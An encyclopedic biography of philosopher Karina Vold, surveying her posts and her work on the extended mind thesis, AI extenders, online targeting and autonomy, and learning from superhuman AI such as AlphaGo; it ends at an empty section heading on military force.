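# Karina Vold: her career and her work on the mind and artificial intelligence

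## Education, posts and affiliations

Karina Vold is a Canadian philosopher of mind and artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Toronto. Throughout her career, she has studied how the tools and machines people use bear on the human mind. Her subjects have included smartphones, written symbols, and websites that use personal data to steer their visitors, and more recently AI systems that outplay human champions. She has also written on whether AI could threaten humanity's existence.

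In *Learning from machines*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute interview about her research, Vold recalled that she took philosophy courses as an undergraduate because she was curious about the mind, and that these led her to the extended mind thesis. This is the claim that objects outside the brain and body can sometimes be part of a person's mind, not merely aids to it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, using the example of two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks the address up. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook,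 and they concluded that what he had written there was part of his belief.

### Toronto and McGill

Vold earned her BA with high distinction at the University of Toronto. The university lists her subjects as philosophy and political science, but she told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that she had studied history and political science. The university's version is probably right about the degree, since Vold also gave philosophy and political science in *Karina Vold*, a short autobiography from her time as a doctoral student. Perhaps she began in history and switched after becoming interested in her philosophy courses.

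She then went to McGill University in Montreal for her doctorate. Her supervisors were Ian Gold, who works on the philosophy of psychiatry and neuroscience, and David Davies, who works on metaphysics and the philosophy of art. In 2015, while still a doctoral student, she published an article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on whether consciousness, as well as belief and memory, could extend beyond the body. Her thesis followed in June 2017. In *Location, location, location*, Vold (2017) argued that the extended mind thesis does not depend on functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. She thanked Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two of the best-known critics of the view she was defending, among others, for comments on drafts. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada (SSHRC), a federal agency, provided part of her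 funding and later paid for some of her work on AI.

### Cambridge and the Digital Charter Fellowship

In 2017 Vold moved to England for a postdoctoral post at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre had opened the year before with money from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and brings together philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists to study how AI may affect society in the near and long term. AI was still an unusual choice for a philosopher, and Vold recalled in an interview for the University of Toronto's *In the mind of the machine* (2025) that people were surprised she was working on it.

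She stayed for about three years. According to the Canadian magazine Policy Options, she was a research associate at the Leverhulme Centre, a research fellow in Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy and a Canada-UK Fellow for Innovation and Entrepreneurship. Her subjects broadened quickly, and by 2019 she had co-written papers on the limits of machine intelligence and the ethics of machines that make moral decisions, as well as an experimental study of how evidence about an offender's brain affects people's judgements about criminal sentences. That year she also won a prize in the American Philosophical Association's opinion-piece contest for an article in the online magazine *Aeon*.

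Vold also held a Digital Charter Fellowship in these years at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Five universities, including Cambridge, founded the institute in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body. It added AI to its remit in 2017 on the government's recommendation.

The Digital Charter was a government programme on norms and rules for life online. Ministers announced it in the 2017 Queen's Speech, which set out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, and published it on 25 January 2018, according to the law firm RPC's *Government publishes Digital Charter*. The stated aim was to make Britain the safest place to be online and the best place to start a digital business. The April 2019 update of the UK government's *Digital Charter* combined broad principles, such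 as respect for personal data, with a long list of measures. Some were already in place, including a code of practice for social media companies. Others were still planned, chiefly a legal duty of care, enforced by an independent regulator, that would require companies to act against harmful content. The government had also created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body whose first projects were to cover the use of data to shape what people experience online and the risk of bias in algorithmic decisions.

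It is less clear what the fellowship involved. Michael Veale, who also held it, described himself at the time as a technology policy researcher at the institute whose subjects included the fairness of public-sector algorithms, European data protection law and the difficulty of governing fast-changing technologies. That suggests a policy research post with room for the holder's own interests, though one person's description is weak evidence of how it worked in general.

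There is no known public record of what Vold did as a fellow. The University of Toronto's official biography, *Karina Vold*, lists the fellowship but gives no project, report or exact dates. It also mentions that she worked with parts of the UK government on data and technology regulation. This may have been fellowship work, but the university does not connect the two. Her Cambridge papers on online targeting (tailoring adverts, news, prices or services to people using data about them) deal with a subject close to the Charter's concerns, but there is no basis for crediting them to the fellowship.

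### The return to Toronto

By 2020 Vold had returned to the University of Toronto as an assistant professor in the Institute for the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology. The institute's courses attract computer scientists, engineers and cognitive scientists as well as humanities students, and Vold has said these students are one reason she considers herself a techno-optimist. She developed new courses on the history and philosophy of AI, on machine learning from a humanities perspective and on the limits of machine intelligence. She said they were among "the courses I wished they'd had 10 years ago".

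Her current rank is not entirely clear. In August 2026 the University of Toronto's Department of Philosophy listed her as an assistant professor, while the university's media office listed her as an associate professor, the next rank up. In March the media office had still listed her as an assistant professor. A promotion in mid-2026 that the department had not yet added to its website would explain the difference, but no announcement confirms one.

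Vold holds a cross-appointment in the Department of Philosophy and is affiliated faculty in the cognitive science programme at the University of Toronto's University College. She is also a faculty associate of the Centre for Ethics, which supports ethics research and public discussion across the university. In March 2025 she advertised a postdoctoral fellowship there on algorithmic bias, one of the centre's current subjects. She has kept a link with Cambridge as an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre.

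Her most active affiliation outside her own department is with the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. The institute grew out of a $100 million gift to the university from the business leaders Gerry Schwartz and Heather Reisman in 2019. It funds research across disciplines on powerful technologies, particularly AI, and how to make them benefit people. Vold was one of its first four Faculty Fellows, in 2020–21.

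Vold's fellowship project began from explainable AI, which tries to make the workings of opaque models intelligible to people. She took up a different question, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Announcing the inaugural cohort of Schwartz Reisman faculty and graduate fellows*, and asked how people can learn enough from an AI system to do some of what it does without it. The fellowship gave her time to apply for an SSHRC grant to expand the project, and she used some of the money to hire graduate students as research assistants. She also edited two special volumes and published five papers during the year, according to the institute's *Inaugural SRI Faculty Fellows build bridges between disciplines and forge new areas*. In 2021 she appeared on a list of 100 "Brilliant Women in AI Ethics".

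When the fellowship ended, she stayed on as a faculty affiliate and later became a research lead, one of a small group of professors who help set the institute's direction and run projects. The institute renewed her in that role for 2025–26. She founded the Technophilosophy Soirée, an evening of talks and discussion held in September, which has covered virtual reality, AI safety and, in 2025, whether an AI system can be a friend. She is also preparing a collection of essays with the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith on how AI may change economies, cultures and human life, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI’s mission forward with new projects*. The volume is to be free to read online in several languages.

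A larger research project followed in 2026, which Vold leads with Ashton Anderson, a computational social scientist at Toronto, and Louis Tay of Purdue University in the United States. They have US$3.6 million over three years to study how to design AI systems that support people's long-term well-being instead of their momentary satisfaction, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*.

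### The AI2050 fellowship and Periscope

Vold also won an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, in the programme's 2022 class, for her work on learning from machines. AI2050 funds research on "hard problems" that its organisers think the world must solve if AI is to benefit society. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, ran the programme at the time; its sister organisation, Schmidt Sciences, runs it now. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reported in *Karina Vold recognized with AI2050 Early Career Fellowship* that she was among the first fifteen early career fellows. The University of Toronto posted its own notice of the award in April 2023, so some accounts may give the later year.

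Her project is about how people can use insights from AI systems to learn and make their own discoveries in fields such as science, medicine and mathematics. It draws on psychology, history and education as well as philosophy and AI research. The project's goal, as described in Schmidt Sciences' *Karina Vold*, requires any method she proposes to respect the limits of what people can take in.

Schmidt Sciences lists the project, which studies human learning, under "alignment", the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. On Vold's reasoning, teaching people what machines have found is a form of safety work, because people could lose access to the most advanced knowledge as AI outperforms them at developing theories and proving theorems. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, she warned that machines might end up "replacing us as thinkers" unless people find ways to keep pace.

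Vold also runs a research group called Periscope, which she named as her lab in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the same statement, she wrote that questions about the precariousness of human life had kept her awake as a child. The group's publications include work by Vold, Amelia Kush and Jessie Hall, then Vold's postdoctoral researcher, on the hidden costs of brain implants meant to sharpen particular mental abilities. In February 2025, Vold and Hall published a popular article on using AI to support human learning. Hall, who has since moved to Carleton College in Minnesota, also lists a joint chapter on the ethics of using AI in organ transplantation. Its co-authors include Rachel Katz, a member of the group and one of Vold's doctoral students.

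### Collaborators

Vold writes much of her work with others, many of whom she met at Cambridge. She worked with José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who studies how to measure intelligence in machines, on AI extenders, which are AI systems so closely coupled to a person's thinking that they work as part of it. She wrote about privacy, autonomy and online targeting with Jess Whittlestone, a specialist in AI ethics and policy. Anna Alexandrova, a Cambridge philosopher of science known for her work on well-being, also worked with her on targeting. Vold wrote a 2019 paper on machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that can reason about right and wrong, with the philosopher Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme Centre; Rune Nyrup, a philosopher of science there; and Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge and the Turing Institute. She and Huw Price,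 a philosopher of physics and the centre's first academic director, wrote about keeping powerful AI in line with human values. The University of Toronto also lists a paper with Dirk Schlimm, a philosopher of mathematics at McGill, on the role of external symbols in mathematical thinking. She wrote a chapter with Daniel R. Harris on AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or, on broader definitions, of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

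## Whether minds extend into tools, and what follows for AI

### The parity argument and consciousness

The best-known case for the extended mind thesis is the parity argument, on which an outside object counts as part of the mind if it plays the role that a part of the brain would play. Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, set it out in steps:

1. What makes something part of a mental state is the role it plays.
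2. Something outside the body can play the same role as a part of the brain that everyone would count as part of a mental state.
3. So something outside the body can be part of a person's mental state.

Otto's notebook is the standard example. He always has it at hand, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there without hesitation. Clark and Chalmers did not mean that a notebook without these features would count as part of its owner's mind.

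They accept that memory and belief can extend in this way, but not consciousness. Chalmers suggested in 2008 that consciousness may need direct access to information at very high bandwidth, and Clark developed the idea the following year. Clark argued that the body slows the flow of information between brain and world, so in humans only neurons work fast enough to produce experience.

Vold replied that computers already carry out more operations per second than brains do. If the worry is instead that neurons connect too slowly to everything else, vision suggests that the connection is fast enough, since what people see changes roughly in step with the world. She also questioned why speed should matter in itself. The parts of a wristwatch move in different ways and at different times, and the watch works because each part does its job at the right moment. Finally, unconscious processes may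 need speed too, as when a skilled driver makes rapid adjustments without being aware of them. If speed keeps consciousness inside the head, it may keep unconscious states there as well, which would undermine the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

She also argued that the limit might only be one of present technology. She imagined doctors treating a deteriorating brain by putting chips that do the work of the lost neurons into a small device, which she called an iCog, worn on the ear and wired to the healthy tissue. If silicon proved too slow, the iCog could contain living neurons, joined to the brain by a long nerve fibre. It would then differ from the rest of the brain only in its position. The argument is weaker than it first seems, because Chalmers had already allowed that some future system might extend consciousness, and Clark had described the limit as a contingent fact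 about humans. The example of an imaginary device does not show that they were wrong about the tools people have now.

Chalmers had said that a case of extended consciousness would need twins who are identical inside but have different experiences. As a present-day example, Vold imagined twins with equally poor sight, one wearing her glasses and the other not. The example is weak because glasses change the light that reaches the eye, so by the time the world looks sharp to one twin, her brain is no longer in the same state as her sister's.

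Vold concluded only that if the parity argument works for beliefs, Clark and Chalmers have given no good reason why it should not work for consciousness too. Someone who rejects the parity argument can accept this and still hold that the whole mind is in the head. The conclusion also needs the first step to be true of experience, and Chalmers thinks that no role could define what an experience is. Vold answered that the first step follows from his own principle of parity, so he would need to explain why he drops it for experience. He seems to have an explanation, since a belief may be a matter of what it leads a person to do, while a pain is also a matter of how it feels.

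She went further in *Can Consciousness Extend?* (2020), defending extended consciousness as a viable theory that might help explain puzzling behaviour in some neurological patients and animals. She derived it from the parity argument, so it depends on the same condition. Her examples of unusual minds included the octopus, whose nervous system is spread through its body. But an octopus's arms are part of the animal, so the example is more relevant to whether a mind needs a single centre than to whether it can extend into tools.

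### What the extended mind thesis requires

Most philosophers on both sides of the debate assumed that the extended mind thesis depends on functionalism, and this assumption exposed the thesis to every existing objection to functionalism. In her doctoral dissertation, Vold argued that it does not depend on functionalism. Functionalism is a view about what mental states are, while multiple realizability, the view that different materials can realize the same state, is about what they consist of. The extended mind thesis, she argued, is about where they are. It commits its defenders only to what she called multiple localizability, the claim that the same type of mental state can occur in different places.

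She illustrated the difference with Clark and Chalmers's example from the computer game Tetris. A player can judge whether a shape will fit by rotating it in imagination, by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in some future version, by using a brain implant. The button challenges the view that all thinking happens in the head, whereas the implant, though an unusual material for a mind, is still inside the skull.

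Her evidence for multiple localizability came from neuroscience. When an early injury damages the language areas on one side of the brain, language can move to the other side. In experiments published in 2000, researchers rewired ferrets so that signals from their eyes went to the area that normally handles hearing, and the animals could process some visual stimuli there. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro denied that this was a case of multiple realizability, because the rewired area developed the columns of cells typical of the visual cortex. His point helped Vold's case, since it meant that the same kind of tissue was doing the same job in a new place. Even someone who rejects multiple realizability because they think pain just is the firing of a certain kind of nerve fibre can accept that those fibres might fire somewhere else.

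In *The What And Where Of Mental States*, a 2016 version of the thesis's central chapter, Vold turned this into a new argument:

1. At least some types of mental state can occur in more than one place.
2. The skull is not a boundary that matters to a theory of the mind.
3. A structure of neurons that is part of a mental state in the brain could equally well sit outside the body, as in the iCog that contains living neurons.
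4. So an object outside the body can be part of a mental state.

The ferrets and the injured patients support only the claim about more than one place, and all of those places are inside a skull. To extend beyond the skull, the argument also needs the claim that the skull does not matter. Vold defended that claim by arguing that critics who deny it beg the question unless they have an independent reason for treating the skull as special. That is a fair reply to someone who merely insists that minds are in heads, but it shifts the burden of proof without showing that the claim is true.

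She presented the paper at an online conference, which published comments on it. Michael Wheeler, who defends the extended mind thesis, agreed that an iCog full of neurons requires neither functionalism nor multiple realizability. But he objected that Vold's argument leaves out the cases that made the thesis famous, such as notebooks and wearable computers. These are not made of brain tissue, so counting them as parts of minds does require multiple realizability. Kenneth Aizawa added that he knew of nobody who thought extended minds impossible; he and Frederick Adams deny only that any exist.

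Vold conceded Wheeler's point and accepted in her finished thesis that Otto's notebook needs multiple realizability as well as multiple localizability. Her argument therefore supports a much narrower claim than the one most people have in mind. It doesn't show that an AI system, which runs on silicon, can be part of a person's mind. Anyone who wants to claim that has to defend multiple realizability or argue for it another way.

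### Causal help and practical reasons

Adams and Aizawa's main objection is that something can help a person think without being part of the thinking. Blood circulation keeps the brain working, for example, but it is not part of the mind. In their view, Clark and Chalmers wrongly concluded that Otto's notebook is part of his mind because he depends on it. The rival "embedded" view holds that thinking can depend on tools without extending into them. A chef who lines up the ingredients in the order of the recipe has less to remember, and a psychologist studying the chef should look at the counter too, but on this view the chef's mind is still in the chef's head. Robert Rupert argued that the embedded view explains everything the extended view does and requires less revision of common sense.

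In *Overcoming Deadlock*, Vold (2018) treated the question of which view is accurate as a stalemate and looked for other reasons to choose between them. Some were scientific, such as simplicity. We can say that Otto went to 53rd Street because he believed the museum was there, without adding a further belief about his notebook. The extended view may also be more useful, since Neil Levy had argued that it directs people with addictions towards changing their surroundings instead of relying on willpower. For explanatory power, Vold turned to a group of Alzheimer's patients in St. Louis whom Zoe Drayson and Clark had discussed. Their poor scores on standard tests implied that they needed full-time care, yet they lived alone successfully. Their homes had labels, message centres, annotated photographs and open storage that kept important things in view. On the extended view, moving into care is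 like a new brain injury, which would explain why Alzheimer's patients often decline sharply afterwards.

Vold took her ethical reasons for the extended view from other philosophers. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, stealing it is closer to kicking him in the head than to stealing his gym bag. On the extended view, labels and photographs can restore a damaged mind, while on the embedded view they are only second best. Vold also used a case from King's 2016 article on learning disability, in which Dana cannot easily compare her options in her head but decides as well as anyone when she can draw a diagram of them. On the extended view the whole achievement is hers, whereas on the embedded view she gets credit only for what her neurons do.

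Practical reasons like these probably cannot settle what minds are, because false theories often yield successful strategies. Sailors navigated for centuries by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turned around the Earth. Levy, however, counted practical success as evidence because he thought a false hypothesis would not yield successful strategies. Vold doubted that usefulness favours the extended view, since an embedded theorist would also tell someone with an addiction to change their surroundings. She also reported Levy's concession that the embedded view can justify protecting Otto's notebook just as strongly. A court could punish the theft of the notebook as severely as an assault without deciding whether it was part of Otto's mind, and if such protection turned out to do harm, that would not show that the notebook was outside his mind.

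Simplicity and explanatory power are better grounds, because scientists do use them to choose between theories. But the St. Louis patients support the extended view less clearly than Vold suggested, because anyone who thinks the patients depend on their labels would also expect them to get worse when the labels are removed. Dana's case is stronger evidence, because the two views differ on how much she can do, but it rests on an intuition about credit that a critic may not share. Vold admitted that some of her reasons were not decisive alone and relied on their combined weight. Together they make a good case for using the extended view in rehabilitation and disability services, but they do not show that Adams and Aizawa are wrong about minds.

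### AI extenders

In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) adopted the extended view and asked what happens when the tool can do cognitive work of its own. They defined a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person to aid or improve cognition, and whose benefit disappears without it. Losing it may even leave the user worse off than before. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

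Hernández-Orallo and Vold used translation as an example. Someone who needs a novel in another language can send the whole text to a translation system, which then works independently and leaves the person's own thinking unchanged. With an AI extender, she works through the text alongside the system, learns where it tends to fail, chooses which passages to give it and corrects the ones that make no sense. They expected that if she knew a little of both languages, she and the system together would translate much better than either could alone. They wrote A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E, to distinguish this from A + E, a collaboration between two separate parties.

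A pen is also closely coupled to its user, but it does no processing. An AI extender can model its user and adapt to her, for instance by learning which words she often uses before she makes a compelling argument and suggesting them when she writes. It may also do things no brain can. The parity argument fails in those cases because it relies on a likeness between the tool and something in the brain. Hernández-Orallo and Vold acknowledged this and appealed to other philosophers' arguments for extension.

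Their definition does not answer the objection that a tool can help someone think without being part of that person's mind. If someone loses a benefit when the tool is taken away, that shows only that the person depended on it. They were willing to count even the sun as an extender for a traveller who steers by it. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), which applies their idea to chatbots, treats their examples as distributed cognition, in which people and tools share the work of thinking, rather than as extended minds, but the practical problems arise on either reading.

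If the translator uses her system every day for ten years, she may end up translating worse without it than she did before she adopted it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold located the danger in what the person can do once the tool fails, even if the coupled system (the person and the tool working as one unit) had been reliable. They cited research showing that people differ in how readily they hand their thinking over to smartphones, but had no measurements of lost skill among users of AI extenders. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* raises the related doubt that AI may enable people to behave as if they were more intelligent without boosting their natural intelligence.

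To help her well, the system also needs a model of how she works and what she overlooks, and the company that runs it could use the same model to influence her. For example, the system might favour one rendering of a disputed political term in passages that she no longer checks. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warned that extenders which monitor people to improve their performance could turn into sophisticated tools for surveillance and manipulation. Otto's unhesitating trust in his notebook helped to make it part of his mind, but the same trust in an AI system would make her easier to manipulate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that, by Clark and Chalmers's conditions, a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended", and prefers the idea of an AI extender because it does not require automatic trust.

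The tool's moral status is a separate problem. Hernández-Orallo and Vold took from the philosopher Richard Heersmink the idea that this status grows with a person's dependence on the tool and its integration into their thinking, whether or not the software can feel. On this view, the company should not alter the translator's system without her permission or remove it when she can no longer afford it, and she should own the translations. This is in tension with the worry about lost skill, because the user who has lost the most ability has the strongest claim to keep the tool. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that developers build extenders people can stop using without becoming helpless, which reduces the conflict.

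### Testing people and AI together

Hernández-Orallo and Vold observed in 2019 that "a great deal" of AI technology helped people complete tasks instead of performing them autonomously, though they gave no count. They complained that researchers treated such systems as second-class, as if they were unfinished automation. They wanted certifiers to test extenders with a variety of users and, above all, to test what happens when an extender changes or stops working. They also warned that laws aimed only at autonomous systems would leave a loophole, because a company could put a heavily assisted person in the same role.

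Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023), in *Your Prompt is My Command*, developed the case for testing people and systems together. Vold and Hernández-Orallo were among the ten authors. They submitted the paper in August 2022, when typical examples were GPT-3, which produces text, and DALL-E, which produces images. Standard tests measure how many tasks a model can do. Schellaert and colleagues asked how useful a model M is to a particular person h:

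V_h(M) = Σ_{t,p} P(t | h) × P(p | t, h, M) × v_h(M, t, p)

Here P(t | h) is the probability that the person needs task t, and P(p | t, h, M) is the probability that she words her request as prompt p. The last term, v_h, is the result's value to her after accounting for the effort of writing the prompt and checking the answer, and for the harm from any mistakes. The sum covers every combination of task and prompt.

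Suppose two people need a model for only one task, which it does perfectly when the prompt is worded correctly and uselessly otherwise. If one person finds the right wording eight times in ten and the other only twice, the model is four times as useful to the first, but a test with fixed prompts would give it a single score.

Schellaert and colleagues also noted that people and models change each other. Users learn which phrases work, and some switch to a language that the model handles better, while developers retrain models on users' feedback. They therefore suggested evaluating the person and the model as one cognitive system. The formula is a proposal, and they did not estimate its terms for any real user. Doing so would take a lot of work, since people's needs and habits differ and change with practice.

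AI agents in 2026 finish long tasks alone, so such models are no longer generally best regarded as extenders rather than autonomous systems. By the standard of the translation example, someone who gives an agent a long job and collects the result has outsourced it. The same model can still be an extender for someone who works closely with it, so the distinction now applies better to uses of AI than to kinds of AI. Hernández-Orallo himself later imagined a future in which AI has every human skill, in *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*.

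Testing an agent alone is the right way to find out whether it can finish a job alone. It does not show whether a particular user will choose a sensible job for it or notice when the result is wrong, and checking a long piece of work can take far more effort than checking a paragraph. It also does not show what happens to the user's own abilities, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats as an empirical question. To answer it, researchers would have to test the same people working without AI, both before they adopted it and after months of use.

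## How AI can influence, teach and support human judgement

### Online targeting and personal autonomy

People who work with an AI extender usually know that they are using it. Online targeting can affect someone's decision without their noticing. Vold and Whittlestone (2019), in *Privacy, Autonomy, and Personalised targeting*, argued that this gives people a new reason to care about privacy, since information about them has become a means of influencing them. The argument runs as follows:

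1. Companies collect records of what people do online, such as the pages they visit and the posts they like.
2. From these records, companies can infer traits that people never disclosed.
3. Companies can use those traits to choose what each person sees, and when and where they see it.
4. Influence of this kind is especially likely to be manipulative, and manipulation weakens personal autonomy, a person's ability to reflect on and freely decide their values and actions, and to act on those choices.
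5. So threats to privacy are increasingly also threats to autonomy.

The first two steps are well supported. Vold and Whittlestone cited research that predicted people's age and gender fairly accurately from their browsing, and their sexual orientation, religion and ethnicity from their Facebook likes. Someone may therefore agree to share data that looks harmless and reveal something they have kept from their family. The law gave such inferences little protection, so Vold and Whittlestone used the term "personally relevant data" for any data that could reveal a personal trait, whatever its legal status.

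Advertisers tailored their messages long before the internet, for example by running toy adverts during cartoons. To explain why the newer kind of tailoring is more likely to manipulate, Vold and Whittlestone borrowed a definition from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence that undermines a person's ability to act on their own reasons. A political campaign that addresses a large crowd has to mention many of its candidate's policies, but if it knows enough about one voter, it can show her only the policies she will like. She may assume that everyone sees the same advert and conclude that the candidate agrees with her about most things. She still weighs up reasons, but the campaign has selected them to lead her to a particular conclusion.

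The companies' aims add to the problem. Facebook wants people to keep using the site, and a user might be better off closing it.

Philosophers before Vold and Whittlestone had linked privacy to autonomy, mostly because people need some freedom from observation to think for themselves. Joseph Kupfer, for example, argued that prisoners who lose all their privacy also lose some of their sense of self. Vold and Whittlestone were more concerned with what observers do with the information they gather. They argued that rules about collecting data are not enough, and that governments also need to consider what companies may infer from the data and how they may use it.

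The argument is weakest on whether targeting works, and Vold and Whittlestone acknowledged that the evidence was mixed. Some studies had found that campaigns tailored to personal characteristics changed consumers' behaviour more effectively, but there was no direct evidence that tailoring messages to personality changed political attitudes or votes. They expected targeting to become more effective as data and modelling improved.

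More recent evidence supports this only in part. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* on experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. Personal information about the user made the models only slightly more persuasive. Training them to persuade, or telling them to fill their arguments with facts and evidence, had a much larger effect. If AI can persuade people without knowing much about them, better privacy will protect them less than Vold and Whittlestone hoped. But the experiments tested open conversations, so they provide little evidence about the hidden selection of news and adverts.

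Even effective targeting need not weaken autonomy. Someone who has bought a fitness tracker may be glad of a well-timed reminder to go for a walk. Vold and Whittlestone proposed five tests for telling acceptable targeting from unacceptable:

- whether it serves the person's own values and interests
- whether the person knows that it is happening, and what information it uses
- whether the person has consented to the collection and use of the data
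- whether it gives a fair picture of the available information and choices
- whether it avoids sensitive data, such as signs of depression

A medical company that tailors treatment to patients' histories, with their consent, passes the tests easily. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy accused of targeting political adverts by personality traits inferred from Facebook, does badly on most of them. Vold and Whittlestone also raised the harder case of a government that personalises its tax reminders so that more people pay on time. The reminders may be accurate, but few taxpayers will have consented, and the aim is the government's. The tests do not settle whether accuracy makes up for the lack of consent.

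For the fourth test, Vold and Whittlestone suggested comparing what someone sees with what they would have seen if the company had no personal data about them. The comparison is useful for checking extreme cases, but it is not neutral either, because an editor who picks one front page for everybody also decides what to leave out.

### The submission to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

In 2019, Vold and Whittlestone, joined by Alexandrova, took these concerns to the UK government's advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had asked for evidence on the harms and benefits of targeting. In *The potential harms of online targeting*, they concentrated on the harms, which they thought people understood less well, and divided them into five kinds: threats to privacy, loss of autonomy, effects on vulnerable people, discrimination, and damage to social values such as democracy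 and solidarity.

The evidence was stronger for some of the five than for others, and some of the strongest concerned discrimination. Facebook had let advertisers hide adverts from certain groups, and the US housing department was suing the company over housing adverts targeted by race and gender. Even without such options, an algorithm that shows an advert to people who resemble those who have already clicked on it can produce a similar result. On vulnerability, Whittlestone and colleagues pointed to reports that advertisers could use Facebook to reach teenagers when they were feeling anxious or overwhelmed. They also cited research that found people were less likely to report divisive political adverts when these were targeted, as the audience tended to agree with them. Targeting can therefore make user reports a weaker check on bad advertising.

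They admitted that the case on autonomy was mostly theoretical. There was less empirical evidence of where and how the harm occurred, and they said it was unclear and somewhat controversial what such evidence would look like. A researcher can count how many people bought something after seeing an advert, but the count does not show whether those people acted on their own reasons. Researchers could tell the buyers afterwards how the company had chosen the advert and ask whether they stood by their decision, although people are not always good judges of what influenced them.

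Whittlestone and colleagues nevertheless advised the Centre to give special attention to the more speculative harms, because these were more likely to go unnoticed. That is a good reason to fund research into them, but a weaker reason to ban anything.

The Centre's final report, *Online targeting* (2020), proposed no specific restrictions. The Centre described the evidence for many of the alleged harms as contested, and its research on public attitudes had found that people did not want targeting to stop. They liked the convenience, but wanted more control and worried about vulnerable people. The Centre made three main sets of recommendations:

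- **Accountability.** The planned regulator for online harms should oversee targeting through a code of practice, with powers to demand information from platforms and send in independent experts to audit them.
- **Transparency.** Platforms should keep public archives of adverts for politics, jobs, credit, housing and age-restricted products. The regulator should be able to make them give independent researchers secure access to data on important public questions.
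- **User control.** The government should support "data intermediaries", organisations that could represent people's interests across several online services.

Access for researchers mattered most for the gap that Whittlestone and colleagues had identified, because the platforms held much of the evidence. The Centre relied on making companies assess the risks and explain what they were doing. It did not adopt anything as strict as Vold and Whittlestone's suggestion that some kinds of data might be off limits.

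There is no known evidence that the submission led to any particular recommendation in the Centre's report. Members of the Centre had attended a workshop that Vold and her co-authors organised in May 2019, and the report also covers autonomy, vulnerability, discrimination and democracy. But the Centre drew on many other sources, including an open call for evidence, public consultation and a review of eight regulators.

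### Learning from machines

Vold's project on learning from machines is about using AI to break people's habits, which targeting often exploits. Her main example is Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. People learn it partly through rules of thumb, such as "the second line is the route to defeat", which warns against playing too close to the edge. In her interview with the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Vold said that such rules help players but can become so fixed that players no longer consider moves that break them.

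In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game, now known as Move 37, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge at a stage when strong players normally kept to the third and fourth. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake, but it proved very effective. Vold placed the move in the fourth game and said that it had arguably won the game for AlphaGo. Lee actually won the fourth game, helped by a famous move of his own, which may explain the confusion.

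Vold also said that AlphaGo had learned the game on its own, without human norms. That better describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero. The 2016 version first trained on records of human games, then improved by playing against itself. This correction barely weakens her argument and may even strengthen it, because it suggests that a player can begin with human habits and still get beyond them.

A Go player can learn from such a program by using it to review her games. It shows her the move it rates highest and estimates how much her own choice reduced her chance of winning. If it keeps recommending a move she would never have considered, she can try out the continuations and begin to see what the move achieves. Unlike an AI extender, the program is not available to her during her next match, so any benefit has to come from what she has learned.

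There is good evidence that human Go play improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 with the best moves a superhuman Go program could find. After superhuman AI arrived, the quality of players' decisions rose significantly, and they made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position.

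To test whether the professionals had simply memorised the program's preferred moves, Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched the AI's choice. The remaining moves still improved sharply, so pure memorisation is an unlikely explanation, though this does not show that the players understood why the new moves were better. Shin and colleagues left open whether AI caused the increase in novelty and whether the novelty caused the better play. They also used a Go program to measure the quality of play, but this is a minor objection because the best programs were by then so much stronger than any human.

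Go is an unusually favourable case because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a player can test a new idea again and again. A doctor who copies an AI system's unexpected recommendation may wait years to learn whether it was right, and may never find out what would have happened otherwise. Vold also mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a machine that had gone beyond human thinking. But a biologist who uses one of its predictions learns about that protein, not how to predict the shape of another.

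According to Schmidt Sciences, Vold has written that medical AI does not have to give explainable recommendations, although explanations would make people more willing to trust it. Explanations might also help doctors learn, but one that persuades a doctor to trust the AI may still teach her too little to make a better diagnosis alone.

### Decisions to use military force

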